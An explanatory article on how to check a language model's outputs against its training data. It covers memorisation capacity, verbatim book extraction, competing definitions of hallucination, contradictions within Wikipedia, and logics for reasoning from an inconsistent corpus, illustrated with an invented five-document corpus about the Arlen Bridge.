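# Checking a language model's outputs against its training data

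## What a language model keeps of its training text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and uses those probabilities to write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers make a language model by collecting a very large body of text, called the training corpus, and adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program predicts that text well. The finished model consists only of the weights, and the developer stores the corpus separately.

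Checking a language model's output against its training data means finding out whether the data support what the model wrote. Such checks are useful because models are known to produce fluent statements that are wrong or that no source supports. Whether the training data support a statement is a separate question from whether the statement is true, and from whether the model "knows" it, in the loose sense of giving it reliably when asked. For example, a corpus can repeat a mistake thousands of times, and a model can fail to give a fact that its corpus contains.

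### Tokens, likelihood and the stages of training

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that splits "Manifesto" into three tokens ("Man", "if" and "esto"). During training, the model reads a stretch of the corpus and, at every position, assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability another time. It does this for trillions of tokens. No step stores the document or records where a prediction came from.

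The probability that a model gives to a whole string of text is the string's likelihood. It is the product of the next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The likelihood of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the text gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate that if each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the likelihood of the whole sequence is about 0.5%, and for 100 such tokens it is about 0.0027%. A low likelihood may therefore mean only that a text is long. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, correct for length by averaging the logarithm of the probability over the tokens.

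A model's weights determine the probability of each possible next token, and a separate decoding procedure picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a model may continue "Harry" with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next, although its weights have not changed (example from Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*).

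A training corpus also comes in stages. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published all the data behind its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it. The version with 32 billion parameters began with pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. More than half of that mix is labeled "synthetic", which mostly means that other language models wrote or rewrote it. Another 100 billion tokens trained the model to handle long documents. Post-training, which shapes how the model behaves with users, used sample answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successful attempts. The model produces those attempts during training, so they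 are not in any collected document. A search of the pretraining text therefore covers nearly all of the corpus by volume but misses some of what shaped an answer.

### A corpus of five documents

An invented example shows what happens to documents when only probabilities remain. The town of Arlen does not exist, and its training corpus has five documents of one sentence each:

- Documents 1, 2 and 3: "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931."
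- Document 4: "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1913."
- Document 5: "The town hall was built in 1925."

The simplest kind of language model counts. To continue "The Arlen Bridge opened in", it tallies the years that followed those words in the corpus. Let the possible years be 1913, 1925, 1931 and 1932. Plain counting would give 1925 and 1932 a probability of zero, and one zero is enough to make the likelihood of a whole text zero. Add-one smoothing, an old remedy, adds one to each count before dividing:

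P(year) = (count + 1) / (4 + 4)

Here the first 4 is the number of bridge sentences and the second is the number of possible years.

| Year | Bridge sentences with this year | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 1 | 2/8 |
| 1925 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1931 | 3 | 4/8 |
| 1932 | 0 | 1/8 |

Greedy decoding always answers 1931. Sampling produces, one time in four, a year that no document gives for the bridge.

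If someone deletes the documents and keeps only the four probabilities, 1925 and 1932 can no longer be told apart, though 1925 appears in the corpus, for the town hall, and 1932 doesn't appear at all. A different corpus could also produce the same probabilities. If it had twelve bridge sentences, seven with 1931, three with 1913, and one each with 1925 and 1932, the same rule would give 8/16, 4/16, 2/16 and 2/16. So nobody can work out from the 1/8 for 1932 whether any document ever gave that year. The 4/8 for 1931 doesn't show where the date came from either, since three people may have looked it up, or two may have copied the third.

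Zhang and colleagues built a counting model of this family from the 1.3 trillion tokens of the open RedPajama corpus, with a smoothing constant of one hundred-millionth instead of one. A neural network uses the same weights for every phrase instead of keeping a separate count for each. Training on a sentence about one bridge therefore also shifts the probabilities for other bridges, and a continuation that never occurred in the training text gets a probability based on its resemblance to ones that did.

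### How much fits in the weights

Whether a large enough network could still keep the documents somewhere among its billions of weights depends on how much each weight can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this by training small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of tokens. Transformers are the network design behind nearly all current language models. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it.

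The amount of a sequence that the model has memorised can be calculated from its likelihood. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The negative base-2 logarithm of a sequence's likelihood is the number of bits needed to write it down for someone who already has the model. If that is 300, the weights hold the other 404. Morris and colleagues added up these differences over a whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

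Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's web collection contains 8.14 trillion tokens, or 36.5 trillion bytes, which averages about 4.5 bytes per token. At that average, the 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining come to roughly 25 terabytes of text. The model's 32 billion parameters, at 3.6 bits each, can hold 14.4 gigabytes. The text is about 1,700 times larger than that capacity, which leaves about one fiftieth of a bit of storage for each training token.

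The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter needs checking because it comes from tiny models and random strings. Morris and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to other setups, and Lemley and Cooper note that people easily mistake it for a general fact about language models. Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each invented fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 with random labels.

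| Assumed storage per parameter | Basis | Room in 32 billion parameters | Pretraining text to room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 bits | random labels | 3.1 GB | 7,900 to 1 |
| 1 bit | facts seen 100 times | 4 GB | 6,200 to 1 |
| 2 bits | facts seen 1,000 times | 8 GB | 3,100 to 1 |
| 3.6 bits | random sequences (Morris and colleagues) | 14.4 GB | 1,700 to 1 |
| 16 bits | every digit of the weight file | 64 GB | 390 to 1 |

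Basareh and colleagues think such figures are too low and attribute them to short training and poor tuning. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 invented facts, showing each fact as many as 40,000 times, and found that the width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, this result leaves out the table of token vectors, which grew along with the number of facts. Also, no developer trains a large model on every web page 40,000 times. In Olmo 3's training data, even the best web pages appear at most seven times.

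The last row of the table shows, without any of these experiments, that the weights cannot hold all the training text, since a 64-gigabyte file cannot contain 25 terabytes. English compresses well, but even if a perfect compressor needed only one bit per character, the text would still take up about 3 terabytes, nearly fifty times the size of the weight file. Many large models are mixtures of experts, networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, but this more elaborate design does not help much. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li in which such a network stores slightly less per parameter than an ordinary one.

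### What survives word for word

The amount a model keeps varies enormously between texts, though the average is one fiftieth of a bit per token. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from a collection known to have been in several models' training data. They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and computed the likelihood that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if that likelihood was at least 0.1%. By that measure, most models had not memorised most books, either in whole or in part. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the exception. Given the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated nearly the whole book, with a match that Lemley and Cooper put at 99.2%.

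The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. The model continued the opening with a plausible imitation that named the hero, James Stark, although his name was not in the prompt. An association between the opening and the name had survived even though the procedure could not extract the book's sentences, as one would expect if training alters probabilities. Lemley and Cooper caution that a failed extraction does not prove that the text is absent from the weights, because another prompt might have extracted it.

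Repetition partly explains why a model memorises some text and not other text. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found in *Memorization* that models reproduce more of a book the more popular it is, and popular books probably occur many times in a web corpus. Unusual text is also more likely to be memorised. When Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from a collection, the most memorised passages were those with the rarest words, many of which were stray lines of Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew in English text. A model is less likely to memorise an ordinary sentence about a provincial bridge, which is neither often repeated nor unusually worded.

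For average text, you can't tell from the likelihood a model assigns to a document whether the document was in its training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rate of guessing this from a model's predictions, and the curve falls to chance once a model has trained on more than about 100 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 32B is past that point, at about 170 tokens per parameter.

Another kind of experiment lets a model search its own training data. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models do this while answering MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This raised scores as much as about five times more training computation would have, on average, and just under three times for the largest model. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared searching text the model had trained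 on with searching text it had never seen, and found that the familiar text gave 72–92% of the benefit of the new text. Some of the information in the familiar text may already have been in the weights but hard to bring out, though either way, training on a document is a poor substitute for being able to search it.

### Three ways to check

People use the phrase "checking against the training data" for three different procedures. One is corpus search, which means searching the training documents themselves. For the Arlen Bridge, a search finds three sentences with 1931 and one with 1913, but it doesn't settle how much agreement should count as consistency. Corpus search also requires access to the corpus, which the developers of most leading models do not give.

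Questioning the model doesn't require any documents. One can ask for the year several times, read the probability of each answer, or ask whether 1931 is right. The results describe the model's weights. The counting model gives 1932 a probability of 1/8, and further questioning cannot show whether that answer came from a document.

The remaining procedure compares the answer with documents that stand in for the corpus, such as an encyclopedia, the live web or another developer's training data. Fang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, whose training corpus Meta has not released. The model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 1.5% to 74.0% when it could search public pretraining collections. A passage found in these collections can help check whether a claim is true. It is only weak evidence of what Llama trained on, although the collections probably overlap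 with Llama's corpus.

### Scoring a detector

A hallucination is a plausible output that is false or unsupported, and studies differ in which they mean. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, tested for falsehood, counting an answer as a hallucination when it did not match a reference answer. A verifier is a program or model that judges whether a single claim holds, with or without documents. A detector is any method that scores how likely an output is to be a hallucination.

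The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.0.

Suppose the counting model answers the bridge question five times, and the detector's score is one minus the probability of the answer. Suppose too that the bridge opened in 1913, so document 4 was right and the other three were wrong.

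| Answer | Score | Unsupported by the corpus? | False? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| 1931 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| 1913 | 0.75 | no | no |
| 1925 | 0.875 | yes | yes |
| 1932 | 0.875 | yes | yes |

If hallucination means "unsupported", there are two hallucinations and three correct outputs, which makes six pairs. The hallucination has the higher score in all six, so the AUROC is 6/6 = 1.0. If hallucination means "false", there are four hallucinations and one correct output, which makes four pairs. The answers 1925 and 1932 score above 1913 and the two answers of 1931 score below it, so the AUROC is 2/4 = 0.5. The detector and the five answers are the same in both calculations, but the second AUROC is lower because the detector's score follows the majority of the documents, which was wrong here.

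## Deciding what an output must be consistent with

Whether an answer about the Arlen Bridge counted as a hallucination depended on whether "hallucination" meant "unsupported" or "false". "Supported by the corpus" can also mean several things, and a claim can meet one definition but not another. The table below shows which of five claims about the bridge meet each of eight definitions.

The example needs a few more invented facts. As before, the bridge really opened in 1913 and the town hall dates from 1925. Document 4 comes from the town archive, while documents 1, 2 and 3 come from travel websites. An engineer named Edith Marlow designed the bridge, but no document mentions her. A claim counts as having a high probability if the counting model gives it a probability of at least one fifth. That model predicts only years, so it doesn't give a probability for the last two claims.

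| Definition | It opened in 1931 | It opened in 1913 | It opened in 1932 | It is younger than the town hall | Edith Marlow designed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wording occurs in the corpus | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| The model gives it a high probability | yes (4/8) | yes (2/8) | no (1/8) | no figure | no figure |
| Some document supports it | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| No document contradicts it | no | no | no | yes | yes |
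| It follows from documents taken together | yes | yes | no | yes (1 and 5) | no |
| Most documents about the bridge support it | yes (3 of 4) | no | no | yes, with document 5 | no |
| The most reliable document about the bridge supports it | no | yes | no | no | no |
| It is true | no | yes | no | no | yes |

A computer can easily check whether a claim's wording occurs in a corpus, but the result is weak evidence of whether the corpus supports the claim. If the travel sites had written "Traffic first crossed the Arlen Bridge in 1931", the first claim would fail the check. If one of them had written "It is a myth that the Arlen Bridge opened in 1932", the third would pass because its wording appears in a sentence that contradicts it.

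A probability test needs a cut-off, and the corpus doesn't determine one. With a cut-off of one fifth, 1913 passes and 1932 fails, but both pass at one tenth and both fail at one third. A neural model assigns a probability to any sentence, but that probability also depends on the sentence's length and phrasing, and whether it reflects meaning at all is a separate problem.

Requiring at least one document to support the output is closer to what people usually mean by consistency. But one mistaken page among millions can meet this requirement, so 1931 and 1913 both pass, although they cannot both be right. The requirement also rejects the claim that the bridge is younger than the town hall, because no single document supports it.

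A definition that requires only that no document contradict a claim is far too lenient about things the corpus never mentions. It accepts the name Edith Marlow, but it would accept any other name too. The definition is too strict when documents disagree, since it rejects both 1931 and 1913. It also misses contradictions that depend on more than one document. Documents 4 and 5 together contradict the claim about the town hall, but neither does so alone.

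If documents may be combined, documents 1 and 5 imply that the bridge is younger than the town hall, but documents 4 and 5 equally imply that it is older. Either inference also requires knowledge that none of the five documents contains, such as that 1931 comes after 1925, so somebody has to decide how much outside knowledge to allow.

Counting documents settles most disputes, but it treats copies as independent evidence, and here it gives the wrong year. Ranking documents by reliability gives the right year, but it usually requires information from outside the documents, such as an archive's good reputation. Most users want outputs to be true, which the corpus alone cannot establish. A checker with only these five documents cannot distinguish the true claim about Marlow from a false one about an invented engineer.

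### The case for judging by the training data

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that a model should be judged by what it had the chance to read. HalluLens is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They call an output a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. They treat factuality, which they define as correctness according to established outside sources, as a separate problem that overlaps with hallucination.

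One taxonomy divides hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, such as a document the user supplied. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" were in use before they were applied this way. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, used them mainly for systems that summarize, translate or rework a source, and judged both types of hallucination against that source. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention, the claim is extrinsic, though it may well be true.

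An output can be a hallucination when checked against the source text but not when checked against the training data. Ji and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model recites a person's phone number from its training corpus, because the number is not in the input. Under the HalluLens definition, this is not an extrinsic hallucination, because the training data support the number.

Bang and colleagues illustrate their distinctions with the Summer Olympics. As of December 2024, the most recent Games were in Paris. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the latest Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. They count this as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, because the answer is out of date but agrees with the training data. If the model answers "Cape Town", which has never hosted the Games, that is an extrinsic hallucination. If the user supplies a document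 that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they were according to the document, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is true.

When training data disagree, HalluLens accepts an output supported by "any part of the training data". Controversial statements are not hallucinations if the training data contain evidence for them. In the bridge corpus, both 1931 and 1913 are therefore acceptable, but claims that the data don't address are not. For example, one HalluLens test question asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, and a model that describes it is hallucinating. An output must therefore have support in the data to count as consistent, even if nothing contradicts it. The rule doesn't specify whether two parts of the data can support a claim jointly, as documents 1 and 5 do.

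Their main argument for this standard is that its oracle, the source of the right answers, is easier to define. Factuality needs an oracle outside the model, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. The oracle for hallucination can be defined relative to the model, since its training data and input are definite bodies of text. They add that the two problems have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when it is uncertain hallucinates less but has no new information, whereas access to new documents can make its answers more factual.

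The argument about the oracle is right in principle, but the standard it sets may be impossible to apply. Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in instead of searching any model's corpus, on the assumption that nearly all advanced models have trained on it. For one task, a language model wrote 5,000 questions with short answers from Wikipedia pages, and another model compared the tested models' replies with those answers. A reply that did not match counted as a hallucination. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o hallucinated in 45% of the answers it attempted.

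That procedure does not follow the rule about "any part" of the data. It would count a wrong reply as a hallucination even if a forum post or an old newspaper in the data supported it. If the Wikipedia page on the Arlen Bridge gave 1913, a model answering 1931 would fail despite the three documents supporting its answer. The 45% therefore measures disagreement with Wikipedia, and the rate of hallucination as defined should be somewhat lower. The questions about invented animals, medicines and shops avoid this problem, since no document should support any description of them.

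Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, use the same tasks but word the definition more cautiously. They define an extrinsic hallucination as one that lacks support in the knowledge a model "is expected to have encountered" in pretraining. This wording is more accurate than the original about what the Wikipedia tasks can measure.

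Separating the two types also has some practical value. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) found that detectors which compare several sampled answers are effective on extrinsic hallucinations but generally fail on intrinsic ones, a difference that one overall score would have missed.

### The case for truth

Someone who asks a chatbot where the last Olympics were wants the correct answer, and a wrong one is no more useful to them if it matches the training data. Many researchers therefore define hallucination by factual accuracy. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, cites a widely used definition of it as plausible but non-factual content. Other researchers combine the two standards. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes extrinsic hallucinations as "inconsistent with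 training data or reality". The "or" causes trouble when an output meets only one of the standards. The Tokyo answer is consistent with the training data but not with reality, so on a literal reading it is a hallucination.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose a way to state which standard is in use. They argue that every definition of hallucination assumes three things:

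- a reference world, which fixes what counts as true
- a view, which is the part of that world the model can see
- a conflict policy, which settles what happens when sources disagree.

An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world, with any disagreements between sources resolved by the conflict policy. Suppose a user gives a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the supplied sentence, but correct if it is the real world.

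For questions asked without an accompanying document, Liu and colleagues use real-world facts as the reference, overriding the model's memory. Their example is a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Under this policy, the answer would be a hallucination even if a thousand training documents had named Murakami.

One could also choose the training corpus as the reference world, and HalluLens would then look like one setting of the same scheme. The two would still differ on claims that the data neither supports nor contradicts. Liu and colleagues allow a claim to be true, false or unknown, and count only false claims as hallucinations. If the five bridge documents are the whole reference world, the claim about Edith Marlow is unknown, so a model that makes it is not hallucinating. Bang and colleagues would call it a hallucination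 because nothing in the data supports it. Their view is more useful for checking outputs against training data, since such a check should catch a model that invents an engineer.

In practice the two camps differ less than their definitions suggest. Liu and colleagues concede that no complete reference world exists for open questions, so a benchmark has to use a bounded source such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues note that about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA, a factuality test, have Wikipedia as a source, and that it ranks models in much the same order as their own test. Wikipedia therefore stands in for the training data in one benchmark and for the world in another. Artificial worlds are an exception because they don't need a stand-in. *HalluWorld* (2026) applies the scheme of Liu and colleagues to chess, grid worlds and computer terminals, where a program tracks the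 exact state and can check every claim against it.

Outdated facts show what each standard is good for. By the standard of truth, "Tokyo" and "Cape Town" are both wrong, which is what matters to the user. A developer also needs to know the likely cause of the error. "Tokyo" suggests that the model learned its documents well and needs newer ones, or access to a search engine, while "Cape Town" suggests a fault in the model that newer documents might not fix. The corpus standard distinguishes the two cases, but if it were the only standard reported, a model whose answers are years out of date would appear to have no errors.

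### Falsehoods that many people repeat

A corpus may also contain many copies of popular misconceptions, which, unlike outdated facts, were never true. To test for this problem, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of 817 questions on health, law, superstition, conspiracy theories and other subjects, all of which some people would answer falsely. They counted an answer as true only if it was literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" was false. A model could also score as truthful by saying "I don't know", and they rated separately whether answers were informative.

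*TruthfulQA* tests for "imitative falsehoods", which it defines as false answers with a high likelihood on the training distribution. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. *TruthfulQA* also includes a question about which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. Models often answer "Gillette", which *DISCO* (2025) attributes to advertising slogans in the training data.

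In 2021, the best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

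Lin and colleagues expected this, because a larger model predicts its training text better and that text contains the superstition. Another possible explanation was that the questions' odd phrasing confused the larger models. To test this, the researchers kept the form of the questions but changed the content so that no misconception was involved, and the larger models then did better. This is indirect but fairly good evidence of imitation. Stronger evidence would come from searching the training data for the false statement itself, which is how the HALoGEN benchmark sorts errors.

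These scores are now dated. Bang and colleagues consider *TruthfulQA* saturated because its questions have entered training data. They also checked a common multiple-choice version with Llama 3.1 405B and found that more than 200 of the answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been correct. Some of the reference answers were also flawed. One was that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, which was untrue for a while after Thailand decriminalized it. *TruthfulQA*'s creators have since released a revised set of 791 questions without the outdated ones.

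If a web page in the training data links knuckle-cracking to arthritis, a model that repeats the claim is not hallucinating under the HalluLens rule. HalluLens accepts this result and classifies *TruthfulQA* as a test of factuality. Requiring support from a majority of documents instead of any one would not necessarily help, since more pages may well repeat a popular myth than correct it. No definition that counts documents can protect users against such errors. To reject the myth, a checker has to weigh sources by reliability or look outside the corpus.

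### How often documents contradict each other

*TruthfulQA* covers subjects on which we would expect a corpus to contain errors. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) measures contradictions in Wikipedia, which many researchers treat as the standard of correctness. It defines a fact from a corpus as inconsistent if some set of documents in the same corpus refutes it.

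Researchers drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia as it stood on November 1, 2024. For each fact, a search system built on a language model looked for passages that might contradict it. The system flagged 44 facts, and human reviewers confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, contradicted another fact in the encyclopedia. The 3.3% is a lower bound because the system may have missed some contradictions. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, which would mean between 37.6 and 121.9 million contradicted facts across the whole encyclopedia.

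Some of the contradictions take several steps to find. A sentence in the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer implied that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 27, 1902, which makes him 34. In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, 54.7% were about numbers, and in 23% of the whole collection the numbers differed by a single unit, often in a date. A typical case would be 1931 versus 1932 for the year a bridge opened.

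Such conflicts also affect tests built from Wikipedia. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims, each labeled by whether Wikipedia supports or refutes it. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims labeled "supports" were involved in a contradiction, so a different choice of article could have changed the label to "refutes". They also found that contradictions affected 4.0% of AmbigQA, a set of questions that should each have a unique answer.

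It is hard to confirm that nothing in a corpus contradicts a fact. Annotators went through an average of 21 passages for each fact they labeled consistent, and Semnani and colleagues say that an exhaustive check of the corpus is not feasible. Even with two passages side by side, whether they contradict each other can depend on convention. The five-cent subway fare of 1904 is worth $2 in 2023 money in one article and $1.70 in another, a difference that may be only rounding. Semnani and colleagues' best automatic system reached an AUROC of 0.75 on a test set of such cases. These difficulties count against any definition that requires the absence of contradiction.

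Nobody edits a web crawl to make its pages agree, so its rate of contradiction is probably higher than Wikipedia's, though these figures do not measure the difference. A definition of corpus consistency therefore has to cover corpora whose documents contradict each other.

### Why ordinary logic breaks down

It may seem natural to treat the documents as premises and call a claim consistent with the corpus if it follows from them. With contradictory premises, however, this accepts everything. The bridge corpus is enough to prove that Napoleon designed the bridge:

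1. The bridge opened in 1931 (document 1).
2. Therefore the bridge opened in 1931 or Napoleon designed it. An "or" statement is true if either half is.
3. The bridge did not open in 1931 (document 4 gives 1913, and a bridge opens only once).
4. Therefore Napoleon designed it, since this is the only half of step 2 that remains.

Each step is valid in classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, and the same four steps would prove that Napoleon did not design the bridge. Logicians call a logic explosive if a contradiction implies every statement, and paraconsistent if it does not. Most standard logics are explosive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains. If a corpus contains millions of contradictions, every output follows from it in classical logic, so testing whether an output follows from the corpus in that sense cannot rule any output out.

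The opposite test also fails. It would count a claim as consistent with the corpus if the documents and the claim together contain no contradiction. No claim can pass, because the documents already contain a contradiction.

### Reasoning from the parts that agree

Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, keep classical logic but apply it only to premises that agree with one another. They divide the premises into maximal consistent subsets. A subset is consistent if it contains no contradiction, and maximal if adding any of the left-out premises would create one. The bridge corpus has two, on the understanding that a bridge opens only once:

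- Subset A contains documents 1, 2, 3 and 5.
- Subset B contains documents 4 and 5.

Document 5 is in both because it doesn't conflict with any other document. Rescher and Manor call a consequence weak if it follows from at least one maximal consistent subset, and inevitable if it follows from all of them.

| Claim | Follows from A | Follows from B | From some subset (weak) | From all subsets (inevitable) |
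|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 | yes | no | yes | no |
| The bridge opened in 1913 | no | yes | yes | no |
| The bridge opened in 1932 | no | no | no | no |
| The bridge is younger than the town hall | yes | no | yes | no |
| The bridge is older than the town hall | no | yes | yes | no |
| Edith Marlow designed the bridge | no | no | no | no |
| The bridge opened in 1913 or 1931 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
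| The bridge did not open in 1932 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The proof about Napoleon no longer works, because steps 1 and 3 need documents that are never in the same subset.

Rescher and Manor find the weak consequences too broad, since they can contradict each other, and the inevitable ones too narrow. In the table, the weak consequences include both that the bridge is younger than the town hall and that it is older, while none of the five original claims is an inevitable consequence. The inevitable consequences are cautious but still useful, since a checker could safely report from them that the bridge opened in 1913 or 1931, and that 1932 is wrong.

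The HalluLens rule resembles the weak standard because it accepts whatever some part of the data supports. This is workable for single claims but can go wrong when an answer contains several. "The bridge opened in 1931 and is older than the town hall" makes two claims that each follow from some subset of the data, but no subset supports both. A checker that judges claims one at a time would pass the whole sentence. To catch the error, it would have to record which documents support each claim and test whether those documents agree.

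Rescher and Manor's middle course is to prefer some subsets to others and accept what follows from all the preferred ones. If the checker prefers the archive to the travel sites, only subset B remains, and the checker accepts that the bridge opened in 1913. The checker can instead prefer the largest subsets, which is roughly a majority vote. Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, points out that it then matters whether repeated premises count separately. Documents 1, 2 and 3 are identical. If they count as three statements, subset A wins by four to two, but if they count as one, the subsets tie at two each and the checker accepts neither year. Removing duplicates from a corpus before searching it could therefore change the verdict, and it should if the travel sites copied one another.

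The largest consistent subset need not be a majority. In an example adapted from Batens, 98 documents each give a different year and two more agree on yet another. Those two form the largest group, so the output must match their year.

Batens also shows that the results depend on how one divides the text into premises. Suppose document 4 read "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1913 and has four arches." As a single premise, it conflicts with the travel sites, so the claim about the arches follows only from subset B. If the sentence is split into two premises, the claim about the arches conflicts with nothing and follows from both subsets. The second result is the sensible one because nobody has disputed the arches, so a checker should divide both documents and outputs into single claims before comparing them.

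## Whether text probabilities carry entailment and contradiction

To compare two claims, a checker has to determine whether one entails or contradicts the other. "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931" entails "The Arlen Bridge opened before 1950", meaning the second must be true if the first is. The first also contradicts "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1913". Training gives a language model only probabilities for strings of text. If those probabilities reflected entailment and contradiction, they could help a checker test an output for consistency without searching the corpus.

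### Likely strings and believed claims

One objection is that a model assigns probabilities to strings, while consistency is a relation between claims. People can word the same claim in many ways, and a string may be likely only because it is common, short or fluent. "Once upon a time there was a princess" is a likely string, but people who write it aren't reporting a fact. The sentence "Edith Marlow designed the Arlen Bridge" is true but unlikely, because her name is rare.

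The laws of probability do not remove the difficulty. They require the probabilities of all complete texts to sum to 1, but this doesn't make the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. Suppose a model can produce only four texts, each consisting of a question and an answer:

| Question | Probability of the text ending in "Yes" | Probability of the text ending in "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Arlen Bridge open in 1931? | 0.35 | 0.15 |
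| Did the Arlen Bridge open in some other year? | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The four probabilities sum to 1, so this is a valid language model. The probability of "Yes" is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7 after the first question and 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 after the second. If we read these as the probabilities of a claim and its negation, they sum to 1.3 instead of 1. No rule of probability requires them to sum to 1, because the two answers follow different strings.

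Comparing the likelihoods of "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge did not open in 1932" is no better as a test of which is true. People seldom write about the years in which a bridge did not open, so the first sentence may be more likely even if it is false.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict their replies so well that it can impersonate one of them in small talk with the other. When the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because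 it has never connected the words to any objects and could not do so by reading more messages.

Their other example is a model trained on Java programs without any inputs or outputs. They say it could not learn to execute the programs. They concede that real code collections include unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input, and that a system able to interpret these tests would have some of the missing information.

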